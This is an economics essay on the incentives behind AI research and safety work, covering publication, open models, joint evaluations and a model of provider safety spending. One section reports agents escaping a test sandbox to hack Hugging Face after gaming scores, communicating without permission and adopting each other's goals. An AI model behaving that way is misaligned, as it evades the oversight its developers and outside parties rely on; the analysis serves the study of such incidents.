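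Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate gains from openness cover less than half of its cost. They attribute the rest to future gains, because what outsiders do with one model helps the developer improve the next. But they inferred the cost from developers' choices, assuming that developers maximized profit, so a developer that opened its model to impress recruits or undercut a rival would look as if it expected future gains. Their estimate of outside users' effect on the next model also comes from only 62 observations and is only weakly distinguishable from zero.

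### What developers now hold back

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes a DeepMind researcher from that report: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now". DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing.

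According to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, researchers said that, besides commercially valuable methods, DeepMind held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others and work that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's. Customers and rival developers could both have used those findings.

Counts of papers show a decline that began earlier. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers* found that companies funded less than 2% of AI papers in 2015 and more than 11% in 2020. The share has since fallen by about 14%, presumably to about 9.5%. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that the proportion of papers with an industry author at five AI conferences had also fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021. The papers that companies still published were better documented than before.

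These counts are a poor measure of secrecy. A company's share falls if universities publish more, and a paper on a minor topic counts as much as the one that introduced the transformer. The conference data also stop in 2024, before the news about DeepMind's embargo. The reports from inside DeepMind are more direct evidence, but they cover only one laboratory.

Secrecy costs other people money when they have to rediscover what somebody already knows. If four rivals each spend $20 million working out a training method that its inventor kept quiet, society pays $80 million and learns nothing new. When failed ideas are kept secret, other laboratories may also spend money trying them again. Scientists who use a closed model in their research can't fully examine the tool that produced their results. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites concerns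 that this is making published findings harder to reproduce.

This loss brings some benefit, since a developer that expects to keep a method to itself for a while has more reason to pay for developing it. But that period is often short. Zeki found that 60% of the research and engineering staff who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that open-weight models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task.

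### What open software and open models are worth

*The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), by Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimates that it would cost $4.15 billion to rewrite the most widely used open-source software from scratch, and $8.8 trillion if every company that uses a program had to write its own copy.

The $8.8 trillion estimate is about 2,100 times the cost of rewriting all the software once, because software is non-rival, meaning many companies can use the same code at the same time. Neither figure measures the social return. The cost of rewriting everything once is a rough lower bound, if the software is worth what it cost. The $8.8 trillion is closer to an upper bound, because without free software, companies would share the cost, buy from a common supplier, or do without.

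*Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 econometric study that estimates open-source software will add about 2.2% to national income in the long run. Such an estimate is difficult to make because it has to separate the effect of open-source software from everything else that makes technically advanced countries rich. The study also covers open-source software in general, and *Beyond the Binary* acknowledges that there is little direct evidence on open-weight AI models.

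The most detailed estimate for AI models comes from a working paper by Nagle and Daniel Yue, which Nagle describes in *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (2025). They used data from OpenRouter, which lets customers send requests to many companies' models. According to MIT Sloan's summary, open models reached about 90% of the performance of closed ones on release and cost 87% less to run, yet handled only 20% of the text. Nagle and Yue calculated that moving customers to open models wherever these were the better deal would save about $25 billion a year.

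That estimate covers the savings customers were missing, not the value open models were already producing. Much of it is also a transfer from developers to customers. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a closed model that costs its developer $30 to run, and switches to an open model that costs $13. The customer saves $87, but society saves only $17 worth of computing. The other $70 was the developer's margin, some of which may have paid for research. Customers may also have had good reasons to pay more, such as reliability or the trouble of switching. The calculation doesn't subtract any harm done with open models.

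The underuse of open-weight models may not have lasted. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, by the investor Tunguz, reports that they processed 69.1% of the text in a later snapshot of OpenRouter. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so the rest of the market may look quite different.

### What universities pay for

Knowledge also moves from universities to companies. Google's transformer built on the 2014 attention paper, and Google paid nothing to use that research, which Canadian public agencies had helped to fund. As one would expect from Nelson's argument, public money paid for the ideas before anyone could tell who would profit from them.

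Universities now find it harder to contribute to basic AI research because so much of the work needs expensive computing. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority* reports that access to the best models and chips is concentrated in a few companies and elite institutions, and that participation in the leading conferences correlates strongly with access to such hardware. Researchers at poorer universities often make do with older models or restricted free versions.

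In 2024 the US National Science Foundation began a pilot programme that gives academics computing time, some of it donated by companies. In 2026 OpenAI announced free access to its best models for 100,000 scientists and mathematicians (*Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*). This access lets them use the models, but not look inside them or change how OpenAI trains them.

Companies also hire most of the AI researchers universities train. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding that 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. Graduates with rare skills can ask for high salaries, so much of the gain from their publicly funded training goes to them rather than to their employers. Everyone else loses the research these graduates would have published at a university and the teaching they would have done. The paper also cites studies that found AI research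 narrowing to fewer tasks and methods, especially where companies were involved.

### OpenAI's mathematics and the research start-ups

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, and OpenAI says they include solutions to hundreds of open problems. Theorems are among the most basic kinds of research, and nobody can patent them. OpenAI published the manuscripts under an open-source licence, so anyone can build on them.

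Giving away the results probably lost OpenAI few sales, and it advertised the model, which OpenAI kept. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company also withheld the prompts and the computing time for each problem, although its advisory group of mathematicians had recommended disclosing such details. A developer can evidently publish discoveries with little loss of revenue while it keeps the means of making more.

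OpenAI put the computing behind an average result at about three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service. It had posed about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. If each attempt took three hours, successful or not, the total would be about 32 hours per group of results.

Other people also have to check the proofs. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that, the day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. About 42% of the main results had a version that a computer could check, leaving mathematicians to work through the rest. OpenAI has promised to pay for workshops on understanding major AI results, but the people who do any further checking are not paid for it.

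In September, after OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now set off a huge AI effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026). Mathematicians may respond by no longer telling each other about promising ideas. If they do, mathematics will benefit from the published proofs but become less open.

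Private investors will pay for some early research, as the research start-ups show. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites *The Economist*'s count of 29 such companies founded over two years, which had raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had a commercial product. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, raised $1 billion within four months of its launch, and its total later reached $8 billion.

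These investors are betting that they will own something valuable, so they fund research whose results a company could keep. Even if no product appears, they can sometimes recover part of their money because a larger company may buy the team. Nvidia bought the team at Essential AI in 2026, which included Ashish Vaswani, a co-author of the transformer paper. Outsiders may see much less of the benefit. Only slightly more than half of the 29 companies had published any code, and that code was often a research demonstration.

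## What AI safety research produces and who benefits from it

Some safety research produces results a company can keep to itself, such as a training method that rivals haven't worked out, but much of therest mostly benefits people who will never hear of it. The table sorts the main outputs by who gains from them and whether their producer can withhold them.

| Output | Who gains | Can its producer withhold it? | Type of good |
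| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training method | The developer and its customers; rivals that learn it; third parties wherever a developer uses it | Yes, until someone publishes it or staff take it elsewhere | Club good while secret, public good once published |
| Test or evaluation tool | Developers, outside testers and regulators; third parties if the results change a decision | Yes | Public good once released, though fixed questions wear out |
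| Interpretability finding | Other researchers, rivals and later generations | Yes | Public good once published |
| Safeguard against misuse | Mainly third parties; the developer avoids some scandals | Yes, and publishing the details can help attackers | Club good if developers share it privately |
| Incident report | Rivals and anyone running similar systems; third parties | Usually, unless the incident hurt outsiders | Public good once published |
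| Evidence that a method fails | Everyone who relies on the method; the developer may lose | Easily | Public good once published |
| A model made safer by any of these | Paying customers; third parties who face less risk | Access to the model, but not the lower risk | Private good for customers, public good for third parties |

A method that one developer keeps secret counts as a club good with a single member. Access to a finished model is a private good because customers compete for the chips that run it.

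Developers can sometimes protect the public better by sharing the details of safety work only with each other than by publishing them in full. For example, a filter that blocks questions about weapons may fail once attackers know how it works.

Developers are more likely to withhold evidence of failure that should be published. Suppose a developer learns that a popular way of monitoring AI systems misses half the sabotage in its tests. Rivals that use the same method would benefit a lot from knowing this, but publishing it would worry the developer's customers and might help somebody sue, so the private return to publishing is negative. Outsiders cannot know that the finding exists.

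### Free knowledge and the cost of using it

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) argues that markets may provide too little AI safety, just as they underprovide other public goods. The paper distinguishes safety itself from the means of achieving it, such as software for testing, scientific understanding and procedures for handling incidents. Unlike safety itself, some of these means can be rival or excludable. For example, specialists who know how to use the software are scarce, even when the software is free.

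In a hypothetical case, a developer spends $20 million inventing a safer training method and publishes it. A rival can read about the method for free but would have to spend $4 million on computing and staff to apply it to its own model. Applying it would be worth $1 million to the rival in avoided embarrassment and $15 million to the public in lower risk. The rival therefore doesn't apply the method, and society loses a net benefit of $12 million.

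Publication made the knowledge free, but the rival still doesn't pay for the harm its model causes. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) lists upfront costs and considerable spillovers among the reasons developers do too little safety research. These could explain why nobody spends the $20 million, but not why the rival refuses to spend the $4 million. The problem is common enough that *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) has a separate category for cases where experts appear to agree on what to do but implementation falls short.

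How much the public gains also depends on how developers' efforts combine. Blomquist and colleagues describe three possibilities, which are easy to write down if *e* stands for each developer's effort:

aggregate effort: protection = *e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ

weakest link: protection = the smallest *e*

single best shot: protection = the largest *e*

Take three developers with efforts of 8, 6 and 1.

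| | Protection now | If the leader adds 1 | If the laggard adds 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aggregate effort | 15 | 16 | 16 |
| Weakest link | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Single best shot | 8 | 9 | 8 |

Once one developer invents a training method, everyone can copy it, which makes the invention close to a "best shot" public good. Protection against misuse is closer to a "weakest link" public good, because a criminal can choose the least guarded model that can do the job. A leading developer may therefore do more good by helping a careless rival apply an existing safeguard than by improving its own.

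Blomquist and colleagues also warn that calling safety a public good could backfire. If everyone is responsible for it, the few companies and governments able to act may escape blame for not acting. Poorer countries may suspect that safety rules will delay their access to AI. Companies that expect to have to give their findings away may do less research, much as Arrow feared for inventions in general. This last objection is serious for research that a company could otherwise sell or use to get ahead, but weaker for research that mainly protects strangers, because the developer was unlikely to be able to charge them anyway.

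### Open tools for testing models

Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, described Anthropic's work to release several of its safety tests for other developers and outside researchers to use. These tests include SHADE-Arena, which checks for sabotage by AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), and an auditing agent. The auditing agent is an AI model that invents unusual situations, holds long conversations with the model under test, and leaves the transcripts for another model to score and people to review.

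Anyone who adopts such a tool avoids the cost of designing it but still has to pay to run it. In one set of tests for cooperation with misuse, Anthropic used about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns, about 52,000 turns in total. Bowman and colleagues called the auditing the most labour-intensive part of their work. Their auditor also ran on a version of Anthropic's Claude model trained to be helpful without the usual refusals. An outside group would probably have to use an ordinary model, which might refuse to play some of the roles the tests need, such as a terrorist.

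An auditing agent that keeps inventing situations should stay useful longer than a fixed list of questions, because developers can't simply train on the answers. But its scores are harder to interpret. Anthropic's auditor started from 250 prompts that Bowman and colleagues described as fairly arbitrary, so they treated the absolute scores as meaningless and looked only at clear differences between models.

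### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Companies do much of their evaluation work in private and publish it late or never. OpenAI and Anthropic made an exception in the summer of 2025. Both relaxed some of the filters that would have interfered with testing, and each then ran its in-house safety tests on the other's public models. They published their results on the same day in August.

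Anthropic's researchers found that two of OpenAI's models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved as well as Claude or better overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with plainly harmful requests. OpenAI (2025) found that Claude followed its instructions well when users tried to override them, but resisted jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's training, less well than o3 and o4-mini. In tests of how often models make things up, Claude refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions.

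Customers gained a comparison that neither company had produced about itself. Each company is biased, since it would like its rival's models to look bad, but both published some results that favoured the competitor, which makes the exercise more believable. They also warned against precise comparisons. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) singled out o3 as the most robust, and its readers could easily miss that warning.

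The exercise probably added more to public knowledge than to either developer's own. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's tests covered situations OpenAI had not prioritized, such as whether a model would leak evidence of its operator's wrongdoing, and Anthropic improved its testing tools. But OpenAI said the weaknesses Anthropic found generally matched its existing research priorities. It had also launched GPT-5, with improvements in several of these areas, before the results came out, so some of the findings were about models it was already replacing.

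Until publication, the results were a club good that only the two companies could use. The access that made them possible could be denied at any time. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reported that Anthropic revoked that access shortly afterwards in a dispute over terms of use. If so, a commercial dispute can quickly end this kind of cooperation, even when both sides have found it useful.

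### Lessons from the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills, the models escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing website. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report on the incident in August. On the same day, METR, which evaluates advanced AI systems, and Redwood Research, a safety research organization, published a 91-page analysis of the models' behaviour, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

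OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to four habits of the agents: cheating to get better scores, continuing with tasks that looked impossible, communicating without permission, and taking on one another's goals. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed among themselves. Another developer could act on that finding immediately by removing hopeless tasks or giving its models an acceptable way to stop.

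Rivals can also learn from how OpenAI handled the early signs. One of its teams had seen some of the unauthorized communication in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related security problem in July didn't grasp its significance. OpenAI's technical report (2026) adds that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. The incident arose in internal tests, where OpenAI used weaker safeguards, partly because it wanted to find out what the models could do.

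Hugging Face suffered the break-in, and OpenAI delayed some of its largest training runs and paid for its own investigation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that two METR employees and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment from OpenAI for the assessment. Rival developers bore none of these burdens but can learn the same lessons by reading both reports for free.

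The case is weak evidence that developers will volunteer such information. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI worked out that its own models were responsible, so OpenAI could hardly have stayed silent. Developers can much more easily conceal accidents that stay inside their own systems.

OpenAI also influenced what outsiders could find out. It gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, which Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, called an excellent precedent. But their agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, and almost all the data came from one week in July. The investigators didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards or planned fixes. METR would like future investigations to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging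 Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Rivals would probably find the check on remedies especially useful, because they would learn which fixes were worth copying, and for now they have only OpenAI's own account.

### What developers publish and what they neglect

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) wrote *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. They found 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024.

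| Area | Papers |
| --- | --- |
| Learning from human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking by AI systems | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems designed to be safe from the start | 2 |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1 |
| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 |
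| Controlling models that may be misaligned | 0 |

Human feedback probably comes first because it makes chatbots more useful as well as better behaved. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to keep neglecting three areas without outside funding: deliberately misaligned models, interactions between AI systems, and systems designed to be safe from the start. Two years later, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were using an unauthorized message board during the week of the Hugging Face attack. This was a damaging failure in an area where the survey had found no papers, though more published research might not have prevented it, and OpenAI may have done relevant work in private.

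The survey measures what companies published, not how much safety research they did. Delaney and colleagues thought robustness research was especially likely to stay secret, because it could teach attackers which defenses they need to overcome. They also corrected an early version that omitted relevant papers because of a coding error. Arthur Conmy, commenting on Stein-Perlman's forum post *IAPS* (2024), checked the field he knew and assumed that all the data were fairly noisy. The large differences in the table probably hold even if he is right, but a difference of one or two papers is not meaningful.

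*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a later survey of a wider range of harms, covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, up to March 2025. It classes 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the universities. Other researchers evidently make heavy use of what these companies publish, which is consistent with large spillovers.

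The companies focused on training and testing models before release. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for problems that arise once a model is in use, such as misinformation, medical and financial uses, and manipulative behaviour. They found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, after adjusting for joint authorship. None of the papers on behaviour dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

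Strauss and colleagues report these totals as 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. These percentages make the neglect look worse than it is because they are shares of all generative AI papers, and only about 16% of the companies' papers concerned safety or reliability. A keyword search will also miss papers that use other words.

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, along with a philosophy that puts unlikely catastrophes ahead of everyday harm. Companies hold detailed records of how people use their models, but evidence of harm in those records could help someone sue them. University researchers don't face the same threat, yet only a slightly larger share of their papers covered these problems. Perhaps legal risk matters less than Strauss and colleagues suppose, or perhaps academics would publish more if they could see the companies' records.

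Only four papers in the collection dealt with moderation and filtering, the safeguards around a model in use. Strauss and colleagues consider this a gap in the research, but developers also have good reason to hide how their filters work from people trying to get past them.

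## When a developer profits from safety work

Developers do a good deal of safety research voluntarily, so they must expect to profit from some of it. A safer model may be more reliable and therefore easier to sell, and some customers will pay extra for a supplier they trust. Safety work can also help a developer avoid losing customers in a scandal, paying damages in a lawsuit, and bearing the cost of rules that a government might impose after an accident. All of these returns are larger when the people harmed can make the developer compensate them.

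### What customers will pay for

Customers have good reason to pay for safety if a failure would cost them money. A bank that lets an AI agent handle its accounts would pay more for one that fraudsters can't trick into moving funds. But the bank gains almost nothing when the same model refuses to help a stranger make a nerve agent.

*The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) tested how much people would pay to protect their own data by letting them bid for a label guaranteeing that an AI service would not leak it. The average bid was close to what the label was worth in theory, and people who chose to use the personalized AI tended to bid more than that. This is encouraging for developers that spend money on security, especially since some earlier studies found that people would pay little for privacy. But the label removed all risk of a leak, which no real company can promise. The bidders were also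 protecting themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence of what they would pay to protect a stranger.

Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that safety helps sell AI models because businesses want ones they can easily control and understand. That is plausible, though he has an interest in saying so. Anthropic's rapid growth doesn't prove him right, because customers may be choosing its models for what they can do. Its revenue grew by 45% in the third quarter of 2026, which was slow by its own standards, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this partly to rivals having better models at the time. If so, a reputation for safety doesn't make up for a weaker product, at least for some customers.

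### Scandals, lawsuits and new rules

Share prices should show how much an AI incident costs a company, but there is little evidence. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) found that five American financial firms lost an average of 21% of their value after such incidents, relative to what investors would normally expect. The wider financial industry lost 0.13% over three days. A 21% loss would be a strong incentive to take care. But with only five firms, one that was in trouble for another reason could account for much of the average, and a bank's losses are a poor guide to an AI developer's.

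*When AI Fails, What Works?* (2026) gives the example of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which rapidly lost more than $100 billion in market value amid criticism of its readiness to compete in AI. Even if the criticism caused the fall, investors may have sold because Alphabet seemed to be behind. A company trying to avoid such a loss might release its next model sooner, with less testing.

Companies' reports to investors give a broader picture of which harms they expect to pay for. American law requires listed companies to describe any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with 1,901 AI incidents to see whether the companies involved had mentioned that type of risk. Companies had mentioned it for 67% of system failures, which include errors, breakdowns and successful attacks on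 AI systems, but for 2% of harms to public information, democracy or the distribution of power.

Two incidents in November 2024 show the difference between harms that can hurt Alphabet's own business and harms that fall mainly on others. Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Abusive output can drive away users and advertisers, and Alphabet had already mentioned the risk of it in its filings. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, threatening their income and press freedom. Those outlets have little power over Google, and Alphabet did not mention this type of risk in its filings before or afterwards.

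Even when filings mentioned a type of harm, they often named only the company as a victim, through fines, lost sales or a damaged reputation. This was the case for 245 of the 383 disclosed incidents involving AI safety, failures and limitations.

Allmendinger and colleagues acknowledge that they observed what companies disclosed, not what the incidents cost. If a filing omits a harm, the harm may have cost the company little, or the company may have failed to report a large cost. The sample also excludes OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not publicly traded. Still, filings mentioned discrimination and privacy risks, whose victims can complain or sue, much more often than harms to society at large. One would expect this if companies mostly disclose harms they may have to pay for.

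Companies' filings omitted the relevant type of risk in 68% of incidents in 2022 but only 26% in the first half of 2026. This may mean that AI accidents have become more expensive, or that lawyers now routinely add a paragraph about AI to annual reports. The figures can't distinguish between these explanations, but the omission rate for harms to society at large barely changed, falling from 99% before 2024 to 96% since.

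Lawsuits can change what a company does when the law gives identifiable victims a claim. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system in 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. People who lose money to deepfake advertisements on a social network have a weaker claim, because American law largely shields platforms from liability for what others post. So a platform saves less in damages by blocking the advertisements.

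In its S-1, the document it filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, Anthropic warns that people harmed by its models could sue and that its insurance might not cover the cost, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that the filing also warns that failing to manage safety risks could damage the company's brand and results. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from angry shareholders, so the warnings don't reveal how likely Anthropic thinks these losses are. A gap in its insurance would give Anthropic more reason to be careful, because it would have to pay the uninsured part itself.

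The filing also shows why avoiding regulation is a weak motive for any one developer to do safety work. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes the filing's warning that a serious incident at any leading developer could bring a public backlash and sweeping new rules for the whole industry. By preventing an accident, Anthropic would therefore also protect its rivals, who would not pay for it.

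### Selling safety in China

Some companies sell safety directly. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes a market that exists largely because China requires developers to file with its internet regulator before launching generative AI services that could influence public opinion. A filing must include a safety report of more than 100 pages and a list of at least 10,000 blocked terms. The developer must also show that its model correctly answers or refuses a large set of test questions.

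A ChinaTalk reporter posed as a student start-up and asked online vendors for help with the regulatory filing needed to launch a model. The vendors quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000) for a full filing. One promised to write the documents in 15 working days and refund the fee if the regulator rejected them. The customer would be paying for permission to launch, and the vendor would earn its fee whether or not the model became any safer.

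Larger firms offer more than paperwork. RealAI sells testing against hostile inputs and monitoring after launch, and publishes research on losing control of AI systems. The developer Zhipu says it has had NetEase, a Chinese technology company, test for dangerous capabilities before release. There is evidently some demand for deeper safety work, but RealAI would not tell ChinaTalk how many customers it had.

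BotSmart, another supplier, claims that China's AI safety market exceeded 89 billion yuan in 2024 and could reach 242 billion by 2028. ChinaTalk doubts the forecast. The regulator has registered a little over 6,000 filings. If each had cost 80,000 yuan, the total would be about 480 million yuan, or about 0.5% of BotSmart's 2024 figure. Most of the market BotSmart describes must be something else, such as ordinary security products.

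A safety company can sell only what its customers have a reason to buy. China's rules mainly concern political and social content, so they create little demand for research on biological weapons or misaligned models. Developers there can also build on models that have already passed review, so each needs to buy less. A later ChinaTalk article reports that independent AI safety work in China has almost no money. American and European suppliers depend more on customers who choose to pay, often because they fear lawsuits, scandals or future rules.

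### How a provider and its clients share the cost

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, calculates how much safety work companies would do if they cared only about profit. The model has one AI provider and *m* client firms that compete with one another. In Tsoy's example, the clients are travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Such an accident costs the agency money through fines or a damaged reputation, but costs the provider nothing directly.

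The provider first decides how much data to collect for safety training. It then bargains with each client over the fee for using its model. Next, each client decides how much safety data of its own to add, and finally the clients choose how much to sell. At every stage, the companies anticipate the later stages.

More data means fewer accidents, with diminishing returns:

client's cost per unit sold = *a* + *b* / (*k* + *n*^ρ)^β

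Here *k* is the client's own safety data and *n* is the provider's, counting the model's basic safety before extra training as 1. *a* is the cost that no amount of data can remove, and *b* is the extra cost of accidents when nobody has added any data. A higher β makes accidents fall faster as data is added. The transferability ρ, which lies between 0 and 1, measures how useful the provider's general data is for the client's task. If ρ is ½, 16 units from the provider are as useful as 4 units collected by the client.

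Each client adds data until another unit would cost more than it saves. This gives it a target, *k*ₘ, for the total amount of useful safety data:

client's own data = *k*ₘ − *n*^ρ, or zero if the provider has already done enough

All the clients use the same model, so one round of work by the provider saves every client money. But by the time they bargain, the provider has already paid for that work and can't recover the cost by walking away. Its bargaining power, φ, is the share it receives of what each client gains from the deal. If φ is ½, a safety improvement worth $1 million to a client raises that client's fee by only $500,000.

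Suppose there are eight clients, φ and ρ are both ½, and a unit of data costs $1 million whoever collects it. Each client pays a fixed subscription and has a target of 6 units. The table shows the effects of the provider collecting more data, in millions of dollars compared with collecting none.

| Provider's *n* | Provider spends | Clients save in total | Provider's extra fees | Provider's net gain | Industry's net gain |
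| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 4 | +1 | +5 |
| 9 | 8 | 16 | 8 | 0 | +8 |
| 16 | 15 | 24 | 12 | −3 | +9 |
| 25 | 24 | 32 | 16 | −8 | +8 |

The provider stops at 4, although the industry as a whole would gain most at 16. With equal data costs, the general formulas are:

provider's choice = (*m*φρ)^(1/(1−ρ)) = (8 × ½ × ½)² = 4

best for the industry = (*m*ρ)^(1/(1−ρ)) = (8 × ½)² = 16

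The best level is 16 only if the clients' target is above 4 units. With a lower target, the clients would have no data collection left to cut before the provider reached 16. The same level also maximizes the combined gains of companies and their customers if the clients' products are similar enough. Tsoy measures similarity by γ, which runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. With eight clients, a γ above about 0.47 is sufficient.

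Moving from 4 to 16 would cost the provider $4 million and leave the clients $8 million better off after paying their higher fees, so the clients could compensate the provider and still gain. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem because negotiating fees one client at a time doesn't produce that payment.

In this example, the provider's low spending doesn't make the travel agencies' chatbots less safe. Each client still reaches its target of 6 units, by collecting 4 units itself when the provider chooses 4, or 2 units when the provider chooses 16. The industry wastes $4 million on work the provider could have done more cheaply for everyone. With enough clients, though, the provider would do so much that the clients would add nothing, and any cut in its spending would make the products less safe.

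Many developers charge by the amount of text processed, which weakens the provider's incentive further. These fees raise a client's cost per sale, so the client loses business to its rivals, and each dollar of fees reduces its profit by more than a dollar. If γ is ½ in the example above, the provider chooses about 2.7 instead of 4.

Among the clients, competition encourages investment in safety. A travel agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so it has more reason to invest than the industry would if it acted as one company. With eight clients, a γ of ½ and a β of 1, the clients' target is about 83% above the level that maximizes industry profit. But it is only about 1% above the level that maximizes the combined gains of companies and customers, which is higher because customers benefit from lower prices.

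These totals leave out any harm to customers or third parties that the clients don't pay for. Tsoy adds uncompensated harm to customers in an extension and finds that this harm doesn't necessarily justify more safety work. Extra safety data makes each sale less likely to end in an accident. But safer products are also cheaper to supply, so companies sell more of them, which leads to more of the accidents that data can't prevent. The net effect depends on what share of accidents more data can prevent.

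The model is purely theoretical and assumes identical clients and a single provider. Tsoy argues informally that the results would be much the same with several providers if switching between them were difficult. The most important restriction is that the model excludes catastrophes and covers only frequent, fairly small accidents, whose frequency falls steadily as training data grows.

Even so, the model helps in judging the common claim that companies' investments in safety will lose money unless governments set standards, which Marta Khomyn makes in an opinion article on Anthropic's share sale. In the example, the claim is wrong for the first $3 million the provider spends, which earns it $4 million in fees, but right if the provider spends the full $16 million.

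### Would developers suffer in a catastrophe too?

Catastrophes might seem to be an exception. A disaster large enough to threaten millions of people would probably ruin the developer that caused it, and its managers and their families might be among the victims. On this view, developers already have every reason to prevent one.

But a company can't lose more than it is worth. The table shows a hypothetical developer worth $1 trillion whose model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. It assumes that the developer pays for all the harm until it has nothing left, though a real developer would probably pay less.

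| Harm if the disaster happens | Society's expected loss | Developer's expected loss, at most |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $0.5 trillion | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| $5 trillion | $50 billion | $10 billion |
| $20 trillion | $200 billion | $10 billion |

For harm of up to $1 trillion, the objection holds, and the developer has as much at stake as society as a whole. In the bottom row, the developer has at most 5% of the total at stake. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $100 billion to society and no more than $5 billion to the developer. If the safeguard cost $20 billion, a developer that cared only about profit would not buy it.

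A trillion dollars is a realistic value for such a company, and CBS News reports that investors expect Anthropic to be worth more. But much of a developer's market value comes from hopes of future profits and would vanish after a disaster. Shareholders would lose that money, but the victims wouldn't receive it. thezvi puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion, which would cover less than 1% of $20 trillion in damage.

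Shareholders might have more at stake than the company does. Khomyn points out that ordinary pension savers now own a good deal of the AI industry through their funds. They also own shares in many other companies, and a $20 trillion disaster would hurt those too. A pension fund could therefore want a developer to be more careful than the developer's own profits justify. But the fund would have to persuade the other owners, and it would bear the cost of trying while every other fund shared the benefit.

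Managers' wish to stay alive is a stronger motive for safety work than money, but it still gives them less reason to do that work than society has. Suppose a manager's decision gives everyone on Earth a one in a thousand chance of dying. Some people would accept that risk to themselves in return for a large fortune. Across eight billion people, it means an average of eight million deaths. The manager has a reason to avoid the danger because they share it, but that reason would be just as strong if nobody else were at risk.

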